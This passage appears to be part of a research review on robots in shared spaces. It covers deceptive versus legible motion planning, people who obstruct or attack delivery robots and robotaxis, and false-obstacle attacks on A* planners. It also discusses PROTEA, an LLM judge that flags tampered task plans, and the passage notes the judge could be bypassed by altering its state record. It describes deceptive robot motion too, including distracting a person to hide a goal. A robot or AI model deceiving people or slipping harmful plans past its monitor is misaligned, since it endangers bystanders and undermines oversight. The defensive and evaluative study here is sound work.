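In all three benchmark domains, the ambiguous plans, which hid the goal, were longer on average than the legible ones because they included time-wasting actions. The researchers also demonstrated both kinds of plan on a real Fetch robot that was following a recipe. To hide the ingredient, the robot asked the person to stir, then picked up an unlabelled container while they were busy. The researchers report no study of how people reacted. Using this tactic around bystanders would be a bad idea, because a distracted person is less likely to notice the robot moving.

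*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) considers a friendly observer and an adversary in the same problem. In its example, a truck collects two packages from two factories that hold two each, so there are six possible pairs. The friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, but the adversary can't. If the truck takes both packages from the first factory, the friend knows exactly which pair it has, while the adversary must still consider all six. If it takes one from each, the friend is left with four possible pairs.

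With n equally likely goals and perfectly rational observers, a plan that leaves the adversary at least k goals and the friend at most j guarantees that

- the adversary identifies the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k
- the friend identifies it with a probability of at least 1/j

The first guarantee is weaker than it looks if the goals are not equally likely. An adversary who knows that 80% of deliveries go to the pharmacy can make a good guess at the destination, even if the robot's movements leave three destinations possible.

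On the three harder benchmarks, the planner's average score was between 0.24 and 0.36, where 1 means the friend knows the goal and the adversary has ruled nothing out. There were five candidate goals, so the adversary had, on average, only about 1 to 1.4 more possibilities left than the friend. The planner ran out of time on 7 of the 90 problems.

The method works only if the observers have different sensors and the robot knows what they are. Kulkarni and colleagues say in a footnote that otherwise there is no question of balancing readability and concealment. This is a problem in a shared lobby, where a nurse and a thief see practically the same thing.

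### A planner for observers with different views

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, apply the idea to continuous motion. Each observer sees part of a flat, open space and has a motive m between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly). The planner looks for the path that maximises

sum over friendly observers of m · legibility + sum over hostile observers of |m| · (1 − legibility)

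Legibility here is the average probability of the true goal over the part of the path that the observer sees, with earlier moments counting for more. If a friend and an adversary see the same part, any gain in legibility for the friend is the same for the adversary. If both also have the same weight, their terms always add up to the same total, and the planner has nothing to optimise.

Yammanuru and colleagues' method, DUBIOUS, starts from a straight line to the goal. In each of 1,000 rounds, it generates 100 randomly altered versions of the path and uses their scores to adjust the path. For hostile observers, the designer chooses in advance between a decoy strategy, in which the robot moves toward a false goal, and an avoidance strategy, in which it stays out of view. The table gives the legibility scores from three simulated scenes with two observers. They report the avoidance strategy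 only for the first scene.

| Scene | Observer (motive) | Straight line | Decoy | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap | Friend (1) | 0.438 | 0.539 | 0.540 |
| | Adversary (−1) | 0.438 | 0.294 | 0 |
| Adversary sees all that the friend sees | Friend (1) | 0.431 | 0.390 | – |
| | Adversary (−0.25) | 0.442 | 0.400 | – |
| Friend sees all that the adversary sees | Friend (0.25) | 0.442 | 0.369 | – |
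| | Adversary (−1) | 0.431 | 0.368 | – |

Where the friend's and adversary's views only partly overlapped, the robot's motion became easier for the friend to read and harder for the adversary. In the other two scenes, legibility fell by similar amounts for both observers, as expected from the formula.

The second scene also reveals a problem with the method. The friend has four times the adversary's weight there, so the robot should lean toward being legible. But by the paper's own objective, DUBIOUS's path scores only 0.540, while the straight line scores 0.571. One likely reason is that the software optimises a slightly different function, which rewards moving toward the decoy. Anyone using the method should at least check that its path scores higher than a straight line.

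Avoidance scores zero by convention when observers see nothing, but a thief choosing among three doors could still guess correctly a third of the time.

All of this assumes that observers stand still and that the robot knows where each one is looking and which of them are adversaries. Yammanuru and colleagues list moving observers and observers who share information as future work. In a hospital, the last assumption is the hardest to meet. A robot that mistakes a visitor for a thief will either mislead the visitor or stay out of their sight, and staying out of sight makes it likely to surprise people when it appears. Even if the robot identifies a thief correctly, the thief can stand next to the nurse and see the same motion the nurse sees.

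### Can a robot do both?

Readability and concealment conflict completely only when friend and adversary see the same movement and want to know the same thing at the same time. This is often not the case in shared spaces. A passer-by needs to know what the robot will do in the next few seconds, while a thief planning an ambush needs to know where it will be in ten minutes.

A robot can randomise its route or schedule while keeping its motion regular. Suppose a hospital robot can take a 60 m route or an 80 m route. Choosing between them at random, with equal probability, adds 12.5 s to the average trip at 0.8 m/s, compared with always taking the shorter one. A thief who waits on one route will miss half the deliveries on average. The robot can still pass everyone it meets in the same way, but ward staff will be less certain when medicines will arrive.

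Readable motion is a bigger disadvantage for the guard robot. If anyone can see at once which door it has chosen, an intruder can wait until it heads for one door and then break in through the other. The table shows the share of break-ins the robot catches. The intruder knows the alternating guard's schedule, and the random guard picks a door at random every minute.

| Break-in takes | Alternating | Random, choice hidden until arrival | Random, choice readable at once |
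|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 minutes | 100% | 87.5% | 75% |

Readable motion gives the intruder a minute's head start. If the doors are close enough together, the guard can make up for this by choosing a door every 30 s, which brings its catch rate for one-minute break-ins back to 50%. Alternating between doors is the best strategy for longer break-ins, so a hospital that can fit locks that take longer to break through may not need a random patrol.

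None of the studies above tested how people respond to random routes combined with regular motion. The nearest evidence is the six-round experiment, in which the motion itself was randomized and people kept being fooled. A designer should therefore keep randomness out of any movement that people nearby rely on.

A second option is to tell friends directly. Sending the robot's destination to the ward's phones gives nurses information that a thief lacks, which is the difference in sensors that Kulkarni and colleagues require. This costs little, but it doesn't help visitors, and anyone who picks up a lost phone could see the destination. A light or an arrow on the robot would reach visitors, but the thief would see it too. That may be acceptable if the signal shows only the next movement. An arrow that comes on 2 s before a turn gives a thief 2 s of notice, or 1.6 m of travel, and reveals little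 about where the robot will go after that. However, 2 s could be enough for someone within arm's reach to block the robot.

Yammanuru and colleagues cite earlier work that plans explicit signals and motion together, and suggest adding such signals to their own problem. Their experiments, like those of Kulkarni and colleagues, were computer tests without human observers, so they did not test whether visitors would notice or understand an arrow.

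The third option is to give up concealment whenever someone is near. In the corridor example, the robot and the person start 6 m apart and meet after 3 s, so the robot would have to start moving legibly at least 6 m away, and farther where people walk faster. Researchers have tested legible and deceptive motion in separate studies with people, but none of these studies tested a robot that switches between the two. The 12-person game suggests that even with switching, people may trust the robot less once they learn it can move deceptively.

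This option also lets a thief make the robot readable by walking up to it. How much that matters depends on what the secrecy was protecting. If the medicines are in a locked compartment, a thief gains very little by knowing which ward they are going to. But if a guard robot's only protection is that nobody knows where it will go next, it loses that protection whenever someone stands beside it, so it is better suited to places that are empty at night.

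## People who obstruct or attack robots

In 2015, Dražen Brščić, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues drove a Robovie 2 robot by remote control around a shopping centre in Osaka. It politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and if they stayed put, it moved off in the opposite direction. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that children blocked the robot on purpose, especially when they were in groups with no adults nearby. Some went on to insult, kick and punch it, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

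### A planner that leaves early

The researchers used these encounters to build a statistical model of when abuse occurs. Its inputs are how long people have been interacting with the robot, how many pedestrians are around, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 m, a rough way to tell adults from children. The robot used this model and a simulator of pedestrian movement to estimate the risk of abuse in advance. When the risk was high, it moved toward a busier area or a taller person. The researchers report that this reduced abuse in the real shopping centre.

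The model rates situations, so it doesn't need to classify individual children as hostile or not. It will still make mistakes. For example, people in wheelchairs are usually below 1.4 m, so the robot may drive away from them, which is rude but does them no physical harm.

*Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* supports having the robot leave early. It divides abuse into four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. The stages come from nine children who all went on to serious abuse, so they can't show how many children stop at the first or second stage.

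A friendlier appearance may not help much. In interviews after the Osaka encounters, 74% of the children called the robot human-like, and half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Aktuálně.cz's *Roboti rozvážejí jídlo, lidé je kopou. Amerika zkouší, zda spolu dokážou žít* reports that Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist who studies why people kick robots, similarly found that human features did not make people more willing to spare a robot. She also found that what people hoped to gain by kicking it mattered more than any wish to punish it.

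### Delivery robots and robotaxis

Adults have treated delivery robots in much the same way. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles pounding a robot, a man in Miami trying to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento filming themselves slamming one into the pavement. About 5,000 delivery robots work in the United States, and an analyst quoted in the article says they mostly operate without incident. Reliable statistics are scarce, partly because companies rarely call the police. The head of Serve Robotics, one of the larger operators, puts incidents at under 1% of 100,000 trips, according to Aktuálně.cz.

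Some people obstruct robots without violence. Mediafax's *Pensionară de 78 de ani, încătușată deoarece a blocat un robot* reports that police in Philadelphia arrested a 78-year-old retired teacher who refused to move out of a delivery robot's way. She said she stood in front of every delivery robot she met because they take work from human couriers.

Avride, which makes that robot, says in Fox News' *MAN VS MACHINE* that its machines usually stop and wait when someone interferes, and that most people lose interest within about a minute. Waiting works with curious passers-by, but it gives protesters what they want. It can also hinder people who are trying to help. Los Angeles Times' *Crowbar attacks, kid mischief, dog pee* (2022) describes delivery robots stuck behind discarded scooters on a university campus. Students cleared the scooters, but the robots did not move because the students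 kept crossing in front of them.

Stopping is more serious for a robotaxi with passengers inside. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco blocked a Waymo, punched its windows and threatened to kill the three people in it. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that Waymo's support staff would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

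*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a May 2026 attack in which two men smashed a Waymo's windscreen and a passenger in the front seat was trapped for about ten minutes. According to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, one of the men had stopped the car by grabbing it, and support staff declined to move it because it was blocked.

Some passengers still prefer driverless cars. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) mentions a man who was riding in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on e-bikes surrounded it. He felt safer than he would have in a taxi, because the car's cameras were recording and a frightened driver might have tried to make him hand over his wallet.

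### Using a robot's caution against it

If someone 50 cm wide stands in the middle of the 2.4 m hospital corridor, the 50 cm wide robot can pass along the wall with 45 cm to spare. But if the person could instantly move at 2 m/s, they would close that gap in 0.225 s, and the robot needs 0.2 s just to react. To be sure of stopping in time, it could pass at no more than 2.5 cm/s.

A limit on the person's acceleration helps the robot much more when the person starts from rest than when they are already walking. At 2 m/s², a person starting from rest needs 0.67 s to close the gap, so the robot could pass at 0.47 m/s. However, if the person steps across whenever the robot sets off, the robot has to stop each time. The person can keep doing this indefinitely at almost no risk, because the robot is designed not to hit them.

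Security researchers use the term *semantic denial of service* for an attack in which someone arranges a harmless scene that an automated car's planner treats, under its rules, as a reason to stop. The sensors and software work as intended. More accurate sensors won't fix this, since the planner already has correct information about the scene.

In the safety games described earlier, a stopped robot counts as safe. This is nearly true for a robot carrying medicines in a locked box, but not for a robotaxi carrying a passenger while someone breaks the windscreen. A robotaxi's definition of failure should therefore include harm to its passengers, although this does not give the car a safe way out when people surround it.

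### False obstacles in the map

An attacker can also delay a robot by giving its planner false information. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tested this with A*, a standard method of finding a route on a map. For each point n that it might explore, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of the route from the start to n, and h is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. It explores the point with the lowest total first. If h never overestimates, A* finds the shortest route on the map it is given.

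The researchers' malicious software added one false obstacle to the robot's internal map without changing its physical surroundings. They tested this with 23 destinations in a simulated warehouse, then with a real Unitree Go1 robot in three small layouts.

| Setting | Average delay | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse | 17.8 s | 36% |
| Real robot, tunnel | 10.1 s | 86% |
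| Real robot, T-wall | 1.6 s | 10% |
| Real robot, turn | 0.2 s | 2% |
| Real robot, average of the three | 4.0 s | 32% |

The delays were slightly smaller on average in the real world, not more pronounced, as they were according to the paper's abstract. The tunnel accounts for most of the delays. The reported 100% success rate on the real robot includes the turn, where the robot lost a quarter of a second.

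Szvoren and colleagues call for more robust planning algorithms, but checking the map against the sensors seems more promising. A* found a good route on a false map, and any other planner that relied on that map would probably have taken a similar detour. The simulated robot's laser scanner could have shown that the floor was clear. The robot shouldn't delete every obstacle the scanner misses, because lasers can also miss glass doors, but it could approach slowly and look again.

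Misleading surroundings can cause a robot to crash as well as delay it. The paper cites earlier work in which minor changes to a robot's environment raised its collision rate to as much as 90%.

### Tampering with the task plan

Some robots have a *task planner* that works above the route planner and turns an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" into a list of actions. If someone tampers with that list, the robot can avoid every collision and still do harm. For example, it might put medicine in a box and, several harmless steps later, throw the box away.

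Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, use a large language model as a judge to catch such plans. The check works as follows:

1. The software removes objects that the plan does not involve from the description of the surroundings.
2. The judge receives the next action, the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far, and decides whether the action is malicious.
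3. If it is, the robot stops. In practice, it then makes a new plan with extra constraints.
4. If not, a second call to a language model updates the state of the objects, and the check moves to the next action.

To test this, the researchers built a dataset called HarmPlan by inserting harmful behaviours into 750 ordinary plans for a household simulator. They wrote 91 of these behaviours, which include creating fire hazards, causing contamination and losing important items. The harmful actions are consecutive in the easy cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones.

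The researchers compared PROTEA with a simpler judge that reads the whole plan and the full description of the surroundings once. In the table, *precision* is the percentage of flagged plans that were malicious, and *recall* is the percentage of malicious plans that the judge caught. The paper reports PROTEA's overall figures for only the first three models.

| Language model | Precision, one reading | Recall, one reading | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
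|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2 | 94.0 | 80.7 | 92.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 85.6 |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9 | 95.5 | 68.9 | 94.6 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 92.4 | 78.7 | – | – |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 91.4 | 53.2 | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 90.3 | 50.7 | – | – |

PROTEA substantially raised recall for the last three models, including on hard cases. With the first three, it caught about as many malicious plans as a single reading did but raised many more false alarms. For every 100 malicious plans in the dataset, false alarms rose from about 10 to 22 with GPT-4o-mini, from 3 to 28 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 7 to 43 with Grok-3-mini. The better recall of the last three models may also have come with more false alarms.

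Altaweel and colleagues explain that these models treated innocent steps, such as walking up to a bin, as signs of future harm. Checking each step also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and these errors are independent, it will stop 18% of harmless 20-step plans. The paper still recommends either method for models that reason step by step, but on these results a single reading of the plan looks better for those models.

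The defence also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and that the robot's record of its surroundings is correct. An attacker who could alter that record, as in the A* experiments, might get a harmful plan past the judge. The researchers' demonstration of a real robot throwing medicine away illustrates the threat more than the defence. An action such as "walk to the kitchen" also doesn't include a speed, so the judge can't check whether the robot will rush past someone on the way. All six language models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

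### When almost everyone flagged is harmless

False alarms are a bigger problem when a robot tries to identify hostile people, because such people are rare. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 95% of hostile people and 5% of everyone else. If 100,000 people pass the robot, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

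Only 95 of the 5,090 people flagged are hostile, or about 1.9%.

The real share of hostile people may be lower still. If 1% of a delivery robot's trips involve one hostile person, and the robot passes 50 people per trip, 1 person in 5,000 is hostile. Of the people the same detector flags, 0.4% would then be hostile.

The detector in the original example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 1.9% to 27%, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. They probably wouldn't be, since a harmless person whose unusual gait triggers the first check may well trigger the second. Prediction from a known mission has the same difficulty, because harmless people also take routes that a thief might take.

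### Choosing a response that can be wrong

In the original example, the robot flags about 53 harmless people for each hostile one. A response is therefore worthwhile only if the good it does when the person is hostile is at least 53 times the harm it does when the person is harmless. The table shows the harm five responses would do, using illustrative figures for each false alarm.

| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Cost per hostile person flagged |
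|---|---|---|
| Slow from 0.8 to 0.4 m/s for 10 m | 12.5 s of delay | 11 minutes of delay |
| Leave by a route 20 m longer | 25 s of delay | 22 minutes of delay |
| Ask a remote worker to look | 2 minutes of staff time | 1.8 hours of staff time |
| Dodge past quickly | A one-in-five chance of startling someone | About 11 people startled |
| Push through | One person pushed | About 53 people pushed |

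Slowing down and leaving have small enough downsides to use on weak evidence. Slowing down won't get rid of a determined obstructer, but leaving often will, and the robot doesn't need to know why the person is there. The Osaka planner worked this way. In a corridor with only one exit, however, the obstructer may be blocking the robot's way out.

Waiting briefly also makes the label more reliable. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who stand in front of the robot is determined to block it, and the rest are curious. Each minute, 90% of the remaining curious people leave, but only 5% of the determined ones do. The chance that someone still there is determined is about 1% after one minute, 46% after three and 89% after four. Calling staff at that point is a much better use of their time than calling them at the start. The person may still be standing there because they are confused or unwell, which a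 remote worker can find out by asking.

Avride's remote workers check a robot's sensor feed if someone tampers with the robot, according to Fox News. Coco, another delivery company, has fitted its robots with an alarm. The alarm may deter vandals, but a loud alarm set off by mistake would probably startle bystanders.

Dodging is a poor choice in a crowded place, and pushing through is worse. A harmless person who gets pushed has no warning and may fall. Pushing is unsafe even when the robot has correctly identified someone as hostile, because that person can be injured too, and there may be a child behind them.

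Attacks on occupied robotaxis are harder to handle. Once someone is smashing the windscreen, there is little doubt about their intent, and staying put may be dangerous for the passenger. SFist asks whether the car should then try to get away even if it might hit the attacker or a pedestrian. A safer compromise would be to let a remote worker authorise a slow move into space that the car's worst-case check finds clear, such as the road behind it. This wouldn't work if onlookers had gathered around the car, as they did in January. The passenger would then still need the police, but the car wouldn't put bystanders at risk to escape.

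### The shop robot in Saratov

Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) reports on security-camera footage from September 2026 in which a robot appeared to fight back after a customer pushed it. The humanoid robot, called Syoma, entertained customers and gave technical advice in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. Shortly after the push, it moved toward the customer and made several movements that looked like kicks, and staff stepped in to stop it.

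Adevărul points out that the footage does not show that the robot decided to attack. The robot's degree of autonomy is unknown. Its movements could have come from a programmed routine, a reaction to contact sensors, or a remote operator. They might also have been an attempt to regain balance, since a legged robot that has been pushed may have to move its feet quickly. The robot's command log, if one exists, could help distinguish these explanations.

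The shop could have reduced the danger without knowing the cause. A robot that advises customers doesn't need kicking routines, so its operators can disable them. It needs to keep its balance when someone bumps into it, but it can do so by stepping away from the person and then standing still. Staff also need a stop button within reach, because anyone who tries to restrain a moving humanoid by hand may be kicked too.

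## Testing planners against simulated difficult people

The shop in Saratov learned what its robot might do after a push because a customer pushed it. It is better to learn this in a simulator, but only if the simulated people are difficult in the same ways as real people.

### Why ordinary trials miss rare failures

Suppose a planner hits someone once in every 10,000 encounters. At 200 encounters a day, it would hit someone about every seven weeks. A trial of 100 encounters would miss the fault 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, a developer would need about 30,000 encounters, or five months of operation.

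Recorded driving data contain few encounters that are useful for testing a planner. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined a large public set of driving recordings from Waymo. The recording car never moves in 20% of them, and 30% begin with no other road user within 10 m. A simulation that starts from such a scene does little to test the planner.

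Simulated pedestrians who cooperate too readily can also hide a planner's failures, as happened with the joint planner for crowds. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) reports results for simulated crowds that do not react to the robot. Two of the planners, BRNE and ORCA, are built on the assumption that pedestrians will help avoid collisions. BRNE collided in 76% of runs and ORCA in 29%, although none of the pedestrians were hostile. Running a planner among simulated pedestrians who do not make way for the robot is probably the easiest useful test.

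In *SidewalkBench* (2026), nine navigation models had an average success rate of 17% when an uncooperative pedestrian approached head-on and 19% when one approached from the side. But the average was only 37% with no pedestrians and 43% when a pedestrian overtook the robot, so many of the failures had nothing to do with people. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) tested how models respond when a pedestrian pauses unexpectedly. Human operators waited correctly in 82% of cases, whereas the models typically gave up on their target or kept moving into the person's space.

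### Failures that no person would cause

In an *adversarial search*, an optimiser controls the simulated person and receives a reward when the robot fails. It learns from each attempt, so it can find a rare failure in far fewer runs than random trials would need.

Unless the search is limited, it finds failures that reveal little about the planner. The person in the corridor can outrun the robot, so the optimiser would learn to make the person run into it. Researchers have built a "suicidal pedestrian" of this kind to test automated cars.

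If the limits are so strict that simulated people can do only what the recordings contain, the search can find only failures that were already recorded. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls the balance between loose and strict limits the central challenge of the field.

### The natural-adversarial frontier

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, proposed measuring the whole range between ordinary and hostile behaviour. Their method, RIGID, trains a simulated person to maximise

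−R(robot, person) − λ · D(person, ordinary person)

where R is the reward that the robot earns with this person, D measures how far the person's motion departs from ordinary motion, and λ sets the price of that departure. A *discriminator*, a neural network that learns to tell the adversary's motion from recordings of ordinary motion, supplies D. The two train in alternation, so the adversary has to keep looking ordinary to a discriminator that keeps improving.

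Suppose the simulated person can do one of three things while a robot tries to help.

| Behaviour | Robot's reward | Departure from ordinary motion | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rests an arm | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Stretches the arm out | 40 | 2 | −40 | −60 | −140 |
| Flails | 0 | 10 | 0 | −100 | −500 |

At λ = 0, the adversary flails, which would make almost any robot fail. At λ = 50, it rests its arm and the robot succeeds. At λ = 10, it stretches its arm out. Developers should worry most about this case because real patients also stretch their arms.

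The adversary's behaviour changes abruptly at certain values of λ, in this example 5 and 30. RIGID therefore tries widely spaced values, finds the adjacent pair with the largest jump in naturalness, and tries more values between them. This requires 54 training runs per robot, or about 650 hours on one processor core.

Each run gives a point on a chart. The horizontal axis is naturalness, the share of the adversary's motion that the discriminator classifies as ordinary. The vertical axis is the harm to the robot's reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The outermost points form the *natural-adversarial frontier*, which shows the most harm the search found at each level of naturalness.

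The *area under the curve* condenses the frontier into one number, and a lower area means a more robust robot. This number can mislead. Suppose robot A's frontier is at 0.9 up to a naturalness of 0.5 and at 0.1 beyond it, while robot B's is at 0.5 throughout. Both areas are 0.5, but only robot A does well with people who move naturally, so a hospital should choose robot A. The full plot is still necessary, as He and colleagues also say.

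### The itch-scratching tests

In the test task, a robot arm attached to a chair must scratch an itch for the simulated person sitting in it. Only the person knows which of two places on their arm itches. The robot earns reward for scratching the right place and loses reward for touching the person elsewhere. Each trial lasts 100 time steps, or 15 seconds, and the robot succeeds if it keeps meaningful contact for 25 of those steps.

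The robots succeeded nearly every time with the simulated person they had trained with. RIGID still found many failures at naturalness values between 0.4 and 0.8.

To see whether people could find worse cases than RIGID had, the researchers had eight novices work with the simulated robot in virtual reality. An expert, one of the researchers, then tried to make it collide. They tested two robots trained by the same ordinary method from different random starting points. All the human attempts fell below the frontier, meaning that RIGID had found worse cases for equally natural motion. The expert found one robot easier to break, because simply extending an arm sent it into an unstable rotation. That robot also had the larger area under its frontier.

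This is encouraging, but two robots and one expert's impression are thin support for the paper's claim that the measure predicts performance in deployment.

To test whether the discriminator's naturalness scores matched human judgment, another 15 novices compared motions from RIGID and from the human users that had similar scores. They did not find a large difference in how closely each resembled the reference motion. However, the questionnaire showed them single moments from each motion, and the discriminator has no memory, so neither check would reveal an implausible movement made up of plausible poses.

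A more serious limitation is that "ordinary" here means similar to 40 recordings of a simulated person, which total about ten minutes. A real patient with a tremor might count as highly unnatural, and the robot's failures with that patient would then count as the least worrying when measured by the area. He et al. recommend using data from real people in future work.

### Four ways of training the robot

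The researchers then compared four ways of training the robot. The success rates are for ordinary motion.

| Training | Area (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated person (baseline) | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM, which learns from varied behaviour | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Baseline, then failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 1.0 |

According to the paper's text, the existing robust methods improve on the baseline's area, but PALM's area is worse than the baseline's. Training with three people does improve the area, but the robot then fails to help about one ordinary person in six. The comparisons also have no error bars, and robots that differ only in their random starting point can have visibly different frontiers, so the gap between 0.630 and 0.584 could well be chance.

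The last method did best, but it had an advantage because the researchers graded the robot with RIGID after training it on failures that RIGID had found. They chose the worst failures with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and mixed them into the training. The result suggests that practising on these failures fixes many of them, but it isn't evidence that the robot would cope better with another kind of search or with real patients. The paper reports no trial in which people tried to make the improved robot fail.

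### Pushing over a four-legged robot

Adversarial search can also test whether a robot stays upright, which matters because a 50 kg robot could injure a bystander if it fell. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested walking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

Using the simplest controller, a simulated robot walked forward at 0.4 m/s while a learned adversary pushed its body with up to 100 N in each direction. The adversary, which could time its pushes to the robot's movements, made the robot fall every time. Four standard tests, which used random, constant or sudden pushes within the same limits, caused no failures in 1,000 trials.

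The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot using joysticks. Only three succeeded, after 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. At that success rate, a company that asked ten such people to test the robot would have a 74% chance that none of them would topple it. An adversary with similar information, restricted to five changes a second, toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds on average.

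The researchers also attacked a much stronger controller that had been part of a winning entry in an underground robotics competition. The adversary could give misleading speed commands, distort the robot's sense of its own tilt by up to 3 degrees, and pull at its feet with up to 15 N. None of these attacks succeeded alone, but every combination of two did, so testing them one at a time would have missed the controller's weaknesses.

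The failure also occurred on the real robot. It began to fall with bad commands and tilt errors of up to 3 degrees, but stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees, as in the simulation. The 3-degree limit is realistic, because the robot's own tilt estimate was sometimes off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor.

Retraining with the adversary in 5% of the simulated runs made this controller withstand new attacks, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. Retraining did not fully fix the simpler controller. Its first adversary could push the robot sideways in only one direction, and after retraining against those pushes, the robot fell when a new adversary pushed it from the other side.

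One of their negative results is also relevant to RIGID. An adversary trained only to lower the robot's reward made it walk badly but did not make it fall. The robot fell only when the researchers rewarded the adversary for the fall itself. *Keep on Going* (2025) gives a humanoid robot's adversary a separate goal for similar reasons. RIGID's adversary aims to lower the reward, so its frontier includes both missed itches and blows to the head. In a follow-up study, five novices rated how dangerous the motions were, but the researchers subtracted each robot's rating for scratching the itch from its rating for danger. A harmless robot that missed the itch would therefore have scored as more dangerous than an equally harmless one that scratched it.

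### Questioning the robot's model of the world

A search can vary only what its simulator represents. In *red teaming*, one group looks for weaknesses in another's plans, and it can also consider what the simulator leaves out. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for robots, developed at NASA and the University of Michigan.

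They start with a small model of the robot's possible states and actions. A scripted chatbot then questions a "blue team", which consists of ChatGPT and one of the authors, in three steps:

1. It lists what could happen after each action in each state, and the blue team corrects the model.
2. It challenges what each action takes for granted, such as that the robot can reach an object or that a grasp will work.
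3. It asks broader questions, for example whether independent sources list failures in this setting.

The blue team revises the model after each step, and the process repeats.

After five rounds in each of eight settings, the researchers tested a standard planning program on 50 tasks per setting, with failure cases taken from outside documents. The program found safe plans for 350 of the 400 tasks, including 100% of those in household assembly and repairs, 88% in cleaning a house with children and pets, and 64% in a nuclear attack scenario taken from a film.

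They also trained two real robots to respond to hazards, using what they had learned from the exercise. A robot in a mock lunar habitat responded correctly in all seven trials, and Valkyrie, a humanoid robot, did so in three of five household trials. Both failures occurred because poor lighting kept Valkyrie from detecting the hazard by colour, a problem that more questioning about hazards would not fix.

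In one setting, the answers began to repeat around the sixth round, and the researchers conclude that the model by then contained enough to plan safely most of the time. But the answers would also repeat if ChatGPT and the author had run out of ideas. A nurse or a cleaner on the blue team would probably have raised different hazards, and the researchers propose recruiting independent experts.

### More realistic pedestrians for automated cars

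Much of the recent work on realistic adversaries concerns cars and uses *closed-loop* tests, in which the planner and the simulated road users react to each other. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) applies much the same idea as RIGID to driving, giving the adversary one reward for endangering the car and another for driving like a human.

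Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, instead search for dangerous timing without changing the pedestrian's behaviour. Their pedestrians come from COMMOTIONS, a model of how people perceive traffic, decide to cross and walk, which earlier researchers had checked against an experiment with human participants. A simulated car approaches a zebra crossing at 30 km/h. For each of 100 simulated individuals, the search looks for the starting time that minimises the time between the car and the pedestrian passing the same point.

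Eight of the 100 simulated people had intervals below the safety limit of 1.5 s. That 8% overstates the share of unsafe crossings, because the search chose the worst timing for each person, and even then these eight had short intervals only some of the time. For example, if dangerous timing came up in one in 20 of their crossings and led to a short interval half the time, 0.2% of all crossings would be unsafe.

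The researchers then tuned the distance at which the car makes an emergency stop, using these eight cases, eight random cases from the same model, or eight cases with an exaggerated jaywalker who may dash, freeze or turn back. They tested each version of the car on the 100 individuals at their worst timing.

| Car tuned on | Shortest interval | Runs with sudden braking | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
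| Nothing (default setting) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like cases | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like cases | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Exaggerated jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the jaywalker made the car overcautious. The extra sudden braking supports this, but a quarter-second delay is small. The comparison is also biased towards the car tuned on risky cases, because those eight cases were among the 100 in the test. The finding that random cases weren't enough is better supported, since the car tuned on them still left some intervals below the limit.

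The study covers one pedestrian, one car and one setting of the car's controls. The researchers add that COMMOTIONS leaves out groups, cultural norms and eye contact.

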